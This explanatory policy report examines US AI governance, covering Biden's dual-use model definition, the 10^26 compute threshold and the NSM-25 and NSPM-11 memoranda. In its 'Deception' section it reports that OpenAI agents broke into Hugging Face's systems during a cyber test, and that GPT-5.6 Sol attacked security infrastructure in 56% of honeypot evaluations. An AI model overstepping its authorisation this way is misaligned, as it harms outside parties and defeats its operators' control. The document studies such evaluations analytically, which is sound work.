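Later events have supported the order's cyber example most strongly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", a threshold in the company's safety rules that none of its earlier models had met. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

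Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during that test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

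These results cover every part of the order's second example: automation, discovery, exploitation and a range of targets. OpenAI's threshold is stricter than the order's wording, which doesn't require well-protected targets or previously unknown flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, could well have qualified under the order too.

OpenAI was judging its own product, and a reputation for unmatched ability can attract customers. But it also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and it limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. Those steps took time and money, so its claim is more credible than an advertisement.

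#### Deception

The evidence on the third example is harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built "honeypot" tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Each test gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried.

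Sol clearly went beyond what its operators had authorized. Whether its behavior meets the order's example depends on how strictly "deception" is read. Breaking into a forbidden system is a failure of control, but OpenAI's description of the honeypot tests does not mention lying or concealment. On a strict reading, the 56% figure shows that Sol evaded control, but not that it did so through deception.

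Another problem is that honeypots show what a model tends to do, while the definition concerns what it can do. Astra's clean record is reassuring about its tendencies, but a model that can break out of a protected browser might also be able to evade a monitor if it tried. A related difficulty affects Anthropic's scores for eight misleading behaviors in its own models. The company advises that the scores are most useful for comparing models with each other, and a regulator could not use such a comparison to determine where "high levels of performance" at deception begins.

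### Capable models below the parameter floor

The definition works less well for small models, because more efficient algorithms undermine a fixed parameter floor much as they do a fixed compute threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain skill at finding software flaws takes 30 billion parameters in 2023 and half as many each year after. By 2025, a model with 7.5 billion parameters has the skill but falls outside the definition. It is as dangerous as the 2023 model and cheaper to run, so more people can use it. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, can have the same effect.

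NTIA conceded in 2024 that many highly capable models with public weights already had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and it listed this as a limitation of its report. It added that the number of parameters needed for advanced capabilities might keep falling, perhaps faster than before.

Biological design tools, which help scientists understand or design things such as DNA sequences and proteins, fit the order's definition less neatly. NTIA noted that they might create new information, whereas language models mostly pass on what is already available. It also noted that tools above the 10-billion-parameter floor were only just appearing. Lowering the floor would not bring in many of the smaller tools, because they would also fail the conditions on broad data and wide use. The drafters apparently saw this gap, because the order's reporting rules set a separate, much lower computing threshold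 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. NTIA wanted officials to discuss sufficiently capable tools of any size alongside the larger models.

In practice, an agency could also label a model dual-use for meeting the size condition, without showing that it was dangerous. NTIA used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms throughout its report, though it acknowledged that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities. It called Mixtral 8x7b, from the French company Mistral AI, a dual-use foundation model, but found in the same report that no current model gave extra help with weapons. Mixtral might have qualified for another reason, such as being easy to modify for cyberattacks, but NTIA did not show that it did.

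A minimum parameter count has advantages. A developer knows its model's parameter count before testing anything, and thousands of small, harmless projects don't have to show that they are harmless. This was a sensible compromise in 2023, but it gets worse each time a small model matches the capabilities of an older, larger one.

### Objections to the definition

The definition has no benchmark, passing score or examiner, so two honest developers could look at similar results and disagree about whether their models qualified. The order left the tests to be written afterward. It gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming and the Energy Department the same time to plan its testing tools, and it directed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. A fixed passing score might not have stayed useful anyway, as the perfect result on ExploitBench suggests.

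The order's definition was usable as a description of what to worry about, but as a legal category it depended on tests that did not exist when Biden signed the order. By 2026 developers had filled much of the gap with their own thresholds, so they now set the standard and assess themselves against it. MCNAIR has urged Anthropic to work with third parties on new tests for the higher weapons level, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

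The words "serious risk", "substantially" and "high levels" are similarly imprecise. One way to make them more precise is to ask what a model adds to what people can already do. NTIA used a version of this approach, which it called marginal risk, for models with public weights. It counted a risk only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, from other technologies such as search engines, and from models whose weights were already public. The comparison with search engines gives "substantially lowering the barrier" a baseline, but how large the difference must be remains a political judgment.

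The definition affects open-weight models most. Anyone can download them and remove their safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer cannot monitor their use or take them back. Because the definition covers models that could easily be modified to become dangerous, it could include an open model that is harmless as released. Supporters of open models feared that restrictions would follow. Open models let universities and small companies do research that would otherwise need a large developer's permission, and let hospitals and banks use AI without sending private data to anyone else.

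The definition does not prohibit anything, though, and the Commerce Department declined to base a ban on it. After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed indicators, and act if the risks grew. The Open Technology Institute welcomed this approach in New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024).

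NTIA acknowledged that monitoring might produce evidence for a restriction only after someone had released the dangerous model and it was too late to recall the weights. Its partial remedy was to watch the best closed models for early warning, because it expected open models to show similar abilities within months or years. If that is right, OpenAI's findings about Astra are the kind of warning NTIA had in mind, and the government has until an open model catches up to decide how to respond.

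## The 10^26 computing threshold

Biden's definition of a dangerous model depended on tests that did not exist yet, so section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department numerical thresholds to use in the meantime. A company had to report to the government if it trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold was much lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, and large computing clusters had a separate threshold. Biden told the department to replace these thresholds with its own technical conditions and to update those conditions regularly.

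| Subject | Threshold in the order | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training | 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training | 69,000 chip-hours, or about $140,000 |
| A computing cluster in one data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second | 100,000 chips |

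The last column assumes chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a leading AI chip in 2023. Training never reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilization, the general threshold works out as

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

At a rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. A developer with 20,000 chips would need 145 days. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates the cost at $70 million, which implies that each chip does almost twice as much useful work per hour. The paper calls its rental price optimistic, and its estimate excludes the cost of staff and earlier experiments.

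A cluster at the reporting threshold has a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, it would reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At 40% utilization, it would take 29 days. Under the cluster rule, officials would have known who owned enough hardware to train a reportable model in about a month, before anyone had trained one.

The order counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic. It does not distinguish between more and less precise operations, so a chip that runs twice as fast at lower precision would reach 10^26 operations in half the time.

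### What companies had to report

A developer above the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training, including how it protected that work from attack. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, the results of its red-team tests, and any safety measures it had taken. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Nobody needed permission to train a model, and no test result could stop a release. Heim and Koessler thought the reporting requirement would still push companies to test their models, because a developer with no results to report would look irresponsible.

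Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defense. The law lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what the defense industry can produce. The Commerce Department used this power on January 26, 2024, two days before its deadline, to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

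The department explained its reasons in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. It said defense contractors would need advanced models to stay competitive, so the government had to know how many American companies could supply them and whether it should stimulate development. Models in military equipment had to be reliable, because accidents could kill people, and they had to withstand cyberattacks. The government also had to prepare for adversaries who might use advanced models to develop weapons.

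Most of this is what a lawyer would write to justify using a law about defense supplies, so it is weak evidence of why the White House wanted the reports. The department's interest in self-replication is better evidence, because a model's ability to copy itself has little to do with the supply of aircraft or radar, and officials had less need to mention it unless some of them were worried about it.

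The order also used 10^26 to identify large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Biden told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained such models. According to the text in the Federal Register, any model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold would count until the department decided which models to cover. This part relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The order therefore used the same number as a rough proxy for the ability to hack and for all the other dangers it addressed.

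### The forecast behind the number

None of these reasons explains why the threshold was 10^26 rather than, say, 10^25. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, pointed out that no government with such a threshold had justified its choice. The best clue is how it compares with the models of the time. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so the threshold was almost five times as high.

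Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about four times a year. At that rate, a developer starting from GPT-4's level in March 2023 would pass 10^26 after

log(4.8) ÷ log(4) ≈ 1.13 years,

or in spring 2024. If the trend held, the order's main threshold would start to apply about six months after Biden signed it. It would catch the next generation of models and none of the existing ones.

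Heim and Koessler distinguished this approach from the European Union's. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a level that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra had probably already passed. The lower threshold reflects a view that the best current models deserve scrutiny, whereas a regulator who chooses 10^26 is more worried about their successors, which may have abilities that nobody has seen before.

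The 10^26 threshold is modest evidence of what officials believed. It was above every existing model and imposed almost no burden at first, so a government that only wanted to look active could also have chosen it. But officials who expected training runs to stop growing would have had little reason to write a rule that would never apply. In the 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department also said that it expected AI to advance "over the next few years" and more companies to come under the rule. Neither the threshold nor that statement shows what officials thought about AGI.

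### Which models have passed it

The first model that clearly passed 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, about nine months later than the simple projection from GPT-4. Grok-3 passed the threshold by a wide margin, using 22 times GPT-4's estimated compute. Four-fold yearly growth would have produced about 14 times GPT-4's compute by that date.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates from mid-2025.

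| Model | Estimated operations | Epoch AI's confidence | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision | No |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low precision | Probably not |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Possibly |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision | Yes |

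The Grok-3 estimate is based on the training time, the hardware and statements from xAI and Musk. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could be above or below the threshold. Epoch AI gave no figure for several other leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. It checked this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put GPT-4.5 above the threshold. A later Epoch AI article used an illustrative cost of $200 million for GPT-4.5's main training run. At the prices assumed above, $200 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

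This uncertainty is an argument for mandatory reports. Outside researchers cannot determine how much computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5, but the company knows and could report the figure on a short form.

By 2025, training a model at the threshold was no longer extraordinary. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development that year, and a $140 million training run is less than 2% of that. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will have passed 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 165 will have passed the EU's 10^25 threshold.

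### The unfinished reporting rule

The proposed rule of September 2024 would have replaced the one-time survey with quarterly reporting. Companies would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. A company that dropped below the threshold would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

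The department kept the general threshold at 10^26 operations. It proposed to define a cluster by connections faster than 300 gigabits a second, up from 100, and to drop the requirement that the machines be in one data center. It left biological models for a separate survey. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Training consists largely of such steps, so a developer who counted each as one could have reported a run of 1.9 × 10^26 operations as 0.95 × 10^26, which is below the threshold.

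The proposal still left an apparent loophole because the trigger was a single training run above 10^26. A developer that trained a model in two runs of 6 × 10^25 each might not have had to report it. The proposal counted fine-tuning as training but did not say whether to add separate runs together.

The trigger also applied to "any AI model". Officials wrote that they intended the rule for dual-use foundation models, but under the trigger's wording, reporting depended only on whether a model exceeded the threshold, regardless of how dangerous it was.

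The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. The range is strangely wide, given that the department had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, although it may have wanted to protect confidential answers. It also said, citing Epoch AI, that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which had instructed the Commerce Department to collect these reports. The department could still have sent out another survey, because its authority under the Defense Production Act came from an earlier order, Executive Order 13603.

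The Biden administration also used the 10^26 threshold in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes. California adopted the same threshold in its 2025 law on frontier models. Trump's Executive Order 14409 instead selects models by their measured cyber abilities.

### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

Hooker, a computer scientist, concluded in 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, answered that training compute was the best available way to find models worth examining. They accused Hooker of misrepresenting the rules that used training compute.

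Their disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Heim and Koessler linked compute to risk only loosely, in three steps. More compute usually lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data. Lower loss usually brings more capabilities, and more capabilities usually bring more risk. These loose links make compute "a very crude proxy". In Hooker's example, two models have the same operation count even though developers gave only one of them safety training.

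Heim and Koessler defended compute as a crude measure that is good enough for deciding which developers to question. Developers can calculate it before training starts, and cloud companies can check it without seeing the model. A company can't easily reduce its compute without making its product worse, and a high threshold spares small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler proposed that regulators then test the models above the threshold and base any further demands on the results. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they begin a full risk assessment.

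By this standard, Biden's order used its threshold properly, since a company training a model with more than 10^26 operations mostly had to provide information. Hooker's objection that compute is a poor indicator of danger would be much stronger against a rule that banned models above the threshold.

However, even a first filter has to identify the right models. A false alarm creates some paperwork for a company, while a miss may leave officials unaware of a model they wanted to know about. Hooker's evidence about better methods is relevant mainly to misses.

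The biological threshold is the hardest to defend. By mid-2024 a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it about sixfold, and Hooker saw no sign that the model was decidedly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training material, because the general threshold, which is a thousand times higher, would then apply. Heim and Koessler also had doubts, noting that specialized biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a great many groups could pass any useful threshold. They added that data quality matters more for these tools than for general models.

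### Better methods and smaller models

Hooker's main evidence was a public leaderboard of language models. In two years, the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15%. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it compares models by size, while the order's threshold is set in operations. Developers can train a small model on so much more text that it takes more operations than a large one. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23. The smaller model used more compute, so its better score would not be evidence against a compute threshold.

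Algorithms have become more efficient, though, so a developer with a modest budget may eventually need far fewer than 10^26 operations to give a model a skill that once took that many. That developer would not have to report anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance.

How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If officials want early notice of abilities that no model has had before, better methods do limited harm to the threshold's usefulness, as long as the developers with the most compute also use them and stay ahead. But a fixed threshold becomes less useful every year if officials want to know about every model that can help someone build a weapon. Biden's order needed to serve both purposes, because the dangerous capabilities it described are still dangerous when a second,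 cheaper model acquires them.

Critics also argued that thresholds make the problem worse. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that they give developers another reason to economize on compute, since a smaller run avoids scrutiny. The order's effect on this was probably tiny. The Commerce Department expected its rule to take 5,000 hours of work a year across all companies. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend 333 hours, or about two months of one employee's time. That is trivial beside the cost of a $140 million training run, which already gave developers a much bigger reason to save compute.

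### Reasoning at run time

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by using more compute each time the model runs. The model can work through a problem in many steps, or it can produce a hundred answers and the developer's software can pick the best. None of this adds to the training total. Hooker cited estimates that techniques outside the main training run improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that a model below the threshold might become as powerful as one above it.

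Adding run-time compute to the count would not solve this. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token. If it generates a million tokens of reasoning before answering a hard question, it uses about 2 × 10^17 operations. The total would reach 10^26 only after half a billion such answers. A single dangerous answer would add almost nothing to the total, while a popular chatbot would pass the threshold just by answering ordinary questions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* makes the related point that such a threshold would depend on both the model and how people use it.

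Extra run-time compute eventually stops helping, and a model at GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times more of it. Based on limits like these, Heim and Koessler predicted in 2024 that improvements after the main training run would not let a model catch up with one trained on "orders of magnitude" more compute. They suggested that regulators could allow a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements.

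### What GPT-5 did to the threshold

Two OpenAI models released in 2025 were a difficult case for both sides. GPT-4.5, released in February, disappointed many people, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* GPT-5, released in August, was better at many useful tasks, such as coding, but probably took less compute to train, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains.

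Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers teach it to be useful, which since about September 2024 has included teaching it to reason through problems at length. Until then, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, though it calls this a rough estimate that is based on limited data and varies by benchmark. In its illustration, pre-training that would have cost $200 million now costs $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million.

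At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, $202 million buys about 1.5 × 10^26 operations and $22 million buys about 1.6 × 10^25. The first model is reportable under Biden's order, but the second, which performs equally well, falls far below the threshold and even below GPT-4's estimated total.

Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times more training compute than GPT-4, which puts them below the 10^26 threshold. The models trained with the most compute were often not the best ones. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, did not clearly beat its rivals. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* based its case on the observation that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, and these findings undercut that case. If the order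 had stayed in force, the Commerce Department would have received a report about Grok-3 but might have received none about several equally important models.

Hooker was therefore right that methods outside traditional training could quickly make a fixed threshold outdated. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, but developers changed their methods within a few months of the paper's publication. Heim and Koessler's narrower prediction held up better, because a tenfold saving is about the size of the safety margin they had suggested and does not show that post-training can make up for a hundredfold difference in compute. With that margin, a regulator would have set the threshold at 10^25, the same as the EU's.

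Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only pre-training compute, because post-training usually added about 1%. That advice is now outdated, and the Commerce Department's broader definition of training was the better choice. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and a count of pre-training alone would then miss half the operations.

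The same arithmetic gives Heim and Koessler some support. Developers could multiply post-training compute without raising the total much only because it started so small. Once post-training takes as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it again requires a much larger total. Epoch AI therefore expected the old trend to return and GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5, though it said a shortage of training data or of suitable practice problems could prevent this. If the forecast is right, the low totals of 2025 were temporary, and a compute threshold will again cover the leading models, along with dozens of others.

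If OpenAI uses a large model to write training material for a small one, the compute used to train the large model arguably counts toward the small one's total too. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate such material. Biden's order does not address this issue, so a developer could train one reportable model and then use it to produce several strong models that it would not have to report.

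### Changing the number over time

Hooker proposed both a threshold that adjusts itself, for example by covering a fixed top percentage of each year's models, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. A percentage threshold would keep up with growth in compute, but it would cover some models even in a year when none were dangerous. A developer also could not be sure before training whether its model would qualify. Heim and Koessler valued compute because a developer can calculate it in advance.

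They preferred to have regulators revise the threshold, which is difficult because there are reasons both to lower it and to raise it. Better methods make models trained with less compute more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips and evidence that large models are safe are reasons to raise it, since regulators would otherwise spend time on models that don't need their attention. In 2025, an official considering GPT-5 could have lowered the threshold to 10^25 to cover the best reasoning models. Based on the projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, that would roughly double the number of models to examine by the end of 2028.

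## Frontier AI in the national security memoranda of 2024 and 2026

On October 24, 2024, a year after adopting the 10^26 threshold, Biden signed a second major text on AI, NSM-25, in which he identified the leading models in a different way. He also instructed the defense, intelligence and other security agencies on using frontier AI, testing it and protecting it from theft. Trump kept the memorandum for more than sixteen months after returning to office, then replaced it on June 5, 2026, with NSPM-11, a much shorter memorandum on the same subject.

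### A definition by benchmark

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) defined a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", as measured by widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capabilities. The definition has no minimum number of operations or parameters.

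The threshold in Executive Order 14110 is based on the computation used in training, while the definition in NSM-25 is based on performance relative to other models, so the two can cover different models. For example, if the best model in the world scores 88% on a respected set of science questions, a hypothetical model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and scores 60% would meet only the executive order's threshold. One that took a tenth as many operations and scores 85% would meet only the NSM-25 definition. That definition would have covered GPT-5, which the computing threshold may well have missed. It also does not have to be updated, because a model stops qualifying once enough better ones appear.

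As with Hooker's percentage threshold, a developer can't tell before training whether its model will qualify. Biden did not specify how near a model must be, which benchmarks count or who decides. The memorandum partly addressed these gaps by giving AISI 180 days to develop or recommend benchmarks in science, mathematics, code generation and general reasoning.

This vagueness did less harm than it would have in the Commerce Department's reporting rule, because Biden used the term mainly to tell agencies which models to test, with the developers' consent. No company faced a penalty for misjudging whether its model met the definition. Models that no longer meet the definition can still be dangerous, but Biden kept the older term "dual-use foundation model" for findings of serious danger.

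NSM-25's focus on frontier models reflected a judgment about where AI was going. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the memorandum mostly does not address the AI of 2012 to 2022, such as face recognition, although those systems already had significant military and intelligence uses.

### What officials expected in October 2024

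The most quoted version of NSM-25's premise comes from a White House fact sheet of the same day, which said that advances at the frontier would have significant implications for national security and foreign policy "in the near future". That wording is not in the memorandum, which is more careful. NSM-25 concedes that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but says that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating". It names four: better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest, and larger training datasets. It concludes from these only that AI "may" continue to become more powerful and general-purpose.

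That forecast is cautious, but outsiders can check the reasons given for it. Readers would have known to trust it less if investors had pulled out or developers had run short of data.

Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University. In his speech, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024), he named three things that set AI apart from earlier technologies: its speed, the uncertainty about its future, and private companies' lead role in its development.

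Sullivan used proteins to illustrate the speed of AI progress. By 2018, scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, sometimes after years of laboratory work on a single one. By 2022, Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions. Sullivan told the officers to imagine the same pace in nuclear physics, rocketry and stealth, and warned that a given AI application "could look fundamentally different six weeks from now". The protein example is limited evidence of how fast general-purpose models improve, because it concerns a specialized system for one well-defined problem.

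Sullivan said that experts disagreed about how AI would develop. Some of those he had consulted expected capabilities to keep growing exponentially, with a historic shift possible "well within this decade". Others thought that progress had stalled or soon would, so applying existing systems would matter most. Sullivan did not choose between these views and said his job was to have the government ready for the whole range of outcomes in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond.

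Sullivan's speech is fair evidence that he gave rapid AI progress a serious probability, since an adviser who thought it absurd would hardly have planned for it in public. The speech doesn't show how high that probability was, and because he covered every outcome, none could prove him wrong. His remarks on electricity suggest that he leaned toward faster progress. He warned that the United States risked falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years, which someone who expected AI to plateau would have had little reason to ask for. CSIS put the country's entire generating capacity at 1,250 gigawatts, so adding 300, for example, would have increased it by 24%.

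Officials were much less specific about what the military would do with frontier models. Sam Bresnick of CSET, a Georgetown University research center, noted that NSM-25 names no military applications for them. He thought their value for command decisions and logistics was still largely unproven. He also saw many uses for smaller models in drones and other equipment, which the memorandum leaves out.

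### The tests that Biden ordered

In his 2024 memorandum, Biden made AISI the government's main point of contact for developers and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified safety tests before and after a model's release. The NSA and the Energy Department were to run classified tests in their own fields. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), a senior official called the memorandum a "formal charter" for AISI.

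| Deadline | Agency | Task |
|---|---|---|
| February 21, 2025 | NSA | Develop fast classified tests of how far models could assist cyberattacks |
| February 21, 2025 | Energy Department | Seek to develop similar tests for nuclear and radiological risks |
| April 22, 2025 | AISI | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release |
| April 22, 2025 | AISI | Issue guidance to developers on testing and managing risks |
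| April 22, 2025 | Energy Department | Complete a first nuclear evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model |
| May 22, 2025 | Energy, Homeland Security, AISI | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats |
| July 21, 2025 | AISI, Energy Department | Send the president the first of their yearly reports on test results |

AISI's first tests had to cover four abilities. Two, helping with cyberattacks and speeding up the development of biological or chemical weapons, were familiar from Executive Order 14110. The other two were carrying out malicious behavior autonomously and automating the development and deployment of other models with such abilities. These are close to what researchers mean by loss of control, although Biden did not use that phrase. The 2023 order had included deception in a definition but assigned no work on it. A year later, AISI had a deadline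 to test for these last two abilities.

The assignment was large for AISI, which had about $10 million a year. CSET counted eight deliverables due within a year for which AISI had full or partial responsibility, and judged that AISI lacked the money and staff for them. CSET also found it unclear how AISI and expert agencies such as the NSA would divide the work. The tests also depended on the developers' cooperation.

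Every deadline in the table fell after Biden left office. Even the 90-day deadlines fell on January 22, 2025, two days after Trump's inauguration. The deadlines are therefore a weaker sign of commitment than they seem, because Biden's White House would not have had to answer for missing them.

### Power, chips, talent and stolen models

Biden gave the White House chief of staff the job of speeding up permits for data centers, power plants and transmission lines, which suggests it was a high priority. But he could only tell the chief of staff to "coordinate" the work. As CSIS explained, much of the authority over money and permits belongs to Congress and to state and local governments.

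The Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had to consider large-scale AI whenever they built or renovated computing facilities. Intelligence officials had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt them.

In the 2024 memorandum, Biden declared it a national security priority to help highly skilled foreigners enter and work in the United States. He told officials to look for ways to speed up visas for people working with sensitive technologies. He signed the memorandum twelve days before an election in which immigration was a leading issue, so these provisions were politically riskier than praise for American innovation.

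The measures against theft focused on "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make it much cheaper to recreate or use a model's capabilities. The chief example is a model's weights, which a thief could use without paying to train the model. Biden also told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques or similar secrets.

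Sullivan announced that threats to the American AI sector were now a top-tier intelligence priority, which would bring more people and money to the problem. In the memorandum's public text, Biden made a weaker commitment, ordering a review of intelligence priorities within 90 days, followed by recommendations. The firmer commitment may be in the classified annex, which mainly concerns threats from adversaries.

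### Trump's four pillars

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump called AI one of the most transformative technologies for national security in American history. He gave no reasons for expecting further progress, whereas Biden had listed four driving forces. Most of the memorandum concerns getting AI to the people who will use it, and is organized under four "pillars."

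- **Adoption:** agencies must make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they should start from commercial or open-source products from many suppliers, and customize or build their own where those do not fit.
- **Assurance:** systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no outsider may be able to switch them off.
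- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for this.

Trump also gave agencies 120 days to update their purchasing procedures and close the "capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to security staff. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads this as a tacit admission that secrecy rules and slow procurement had left the military behind. Closing the gap is worthwhile only if new models are much better than slightly older ones, so the instruction rests on the assumption that progress is fast, though Trump made no forecast.

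The yearly reviews reflect the same assumption. Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year. The existing version, from 2023, requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Agencies must also review their other AI policies annually. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 describes the reviews as a way to keep pace with a rapidly advancing frontier. Biden had also ordered departments to review their AI guidance every year. A yearly cycle is slow if Sullivan was right that an application can change fundamentally in six weeks.

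### The rule against disabling military AI

The most distinctive rule in NSPM-11 limits the control that companies keep over the models they supply. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on. Nobody may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. For example, a company that provides a model for planning supply flights could not keep a remote off switch or quietly replace the model with a version that refuses certain requests.

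As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz connect the rule to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company wanted its contract to prohibit using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed any use it considered lawful and sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. Nguyen, a former NSA official, thinks the rule settles who controls a system once the military has it, but leaves open whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should decide which uses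 are acceptable.

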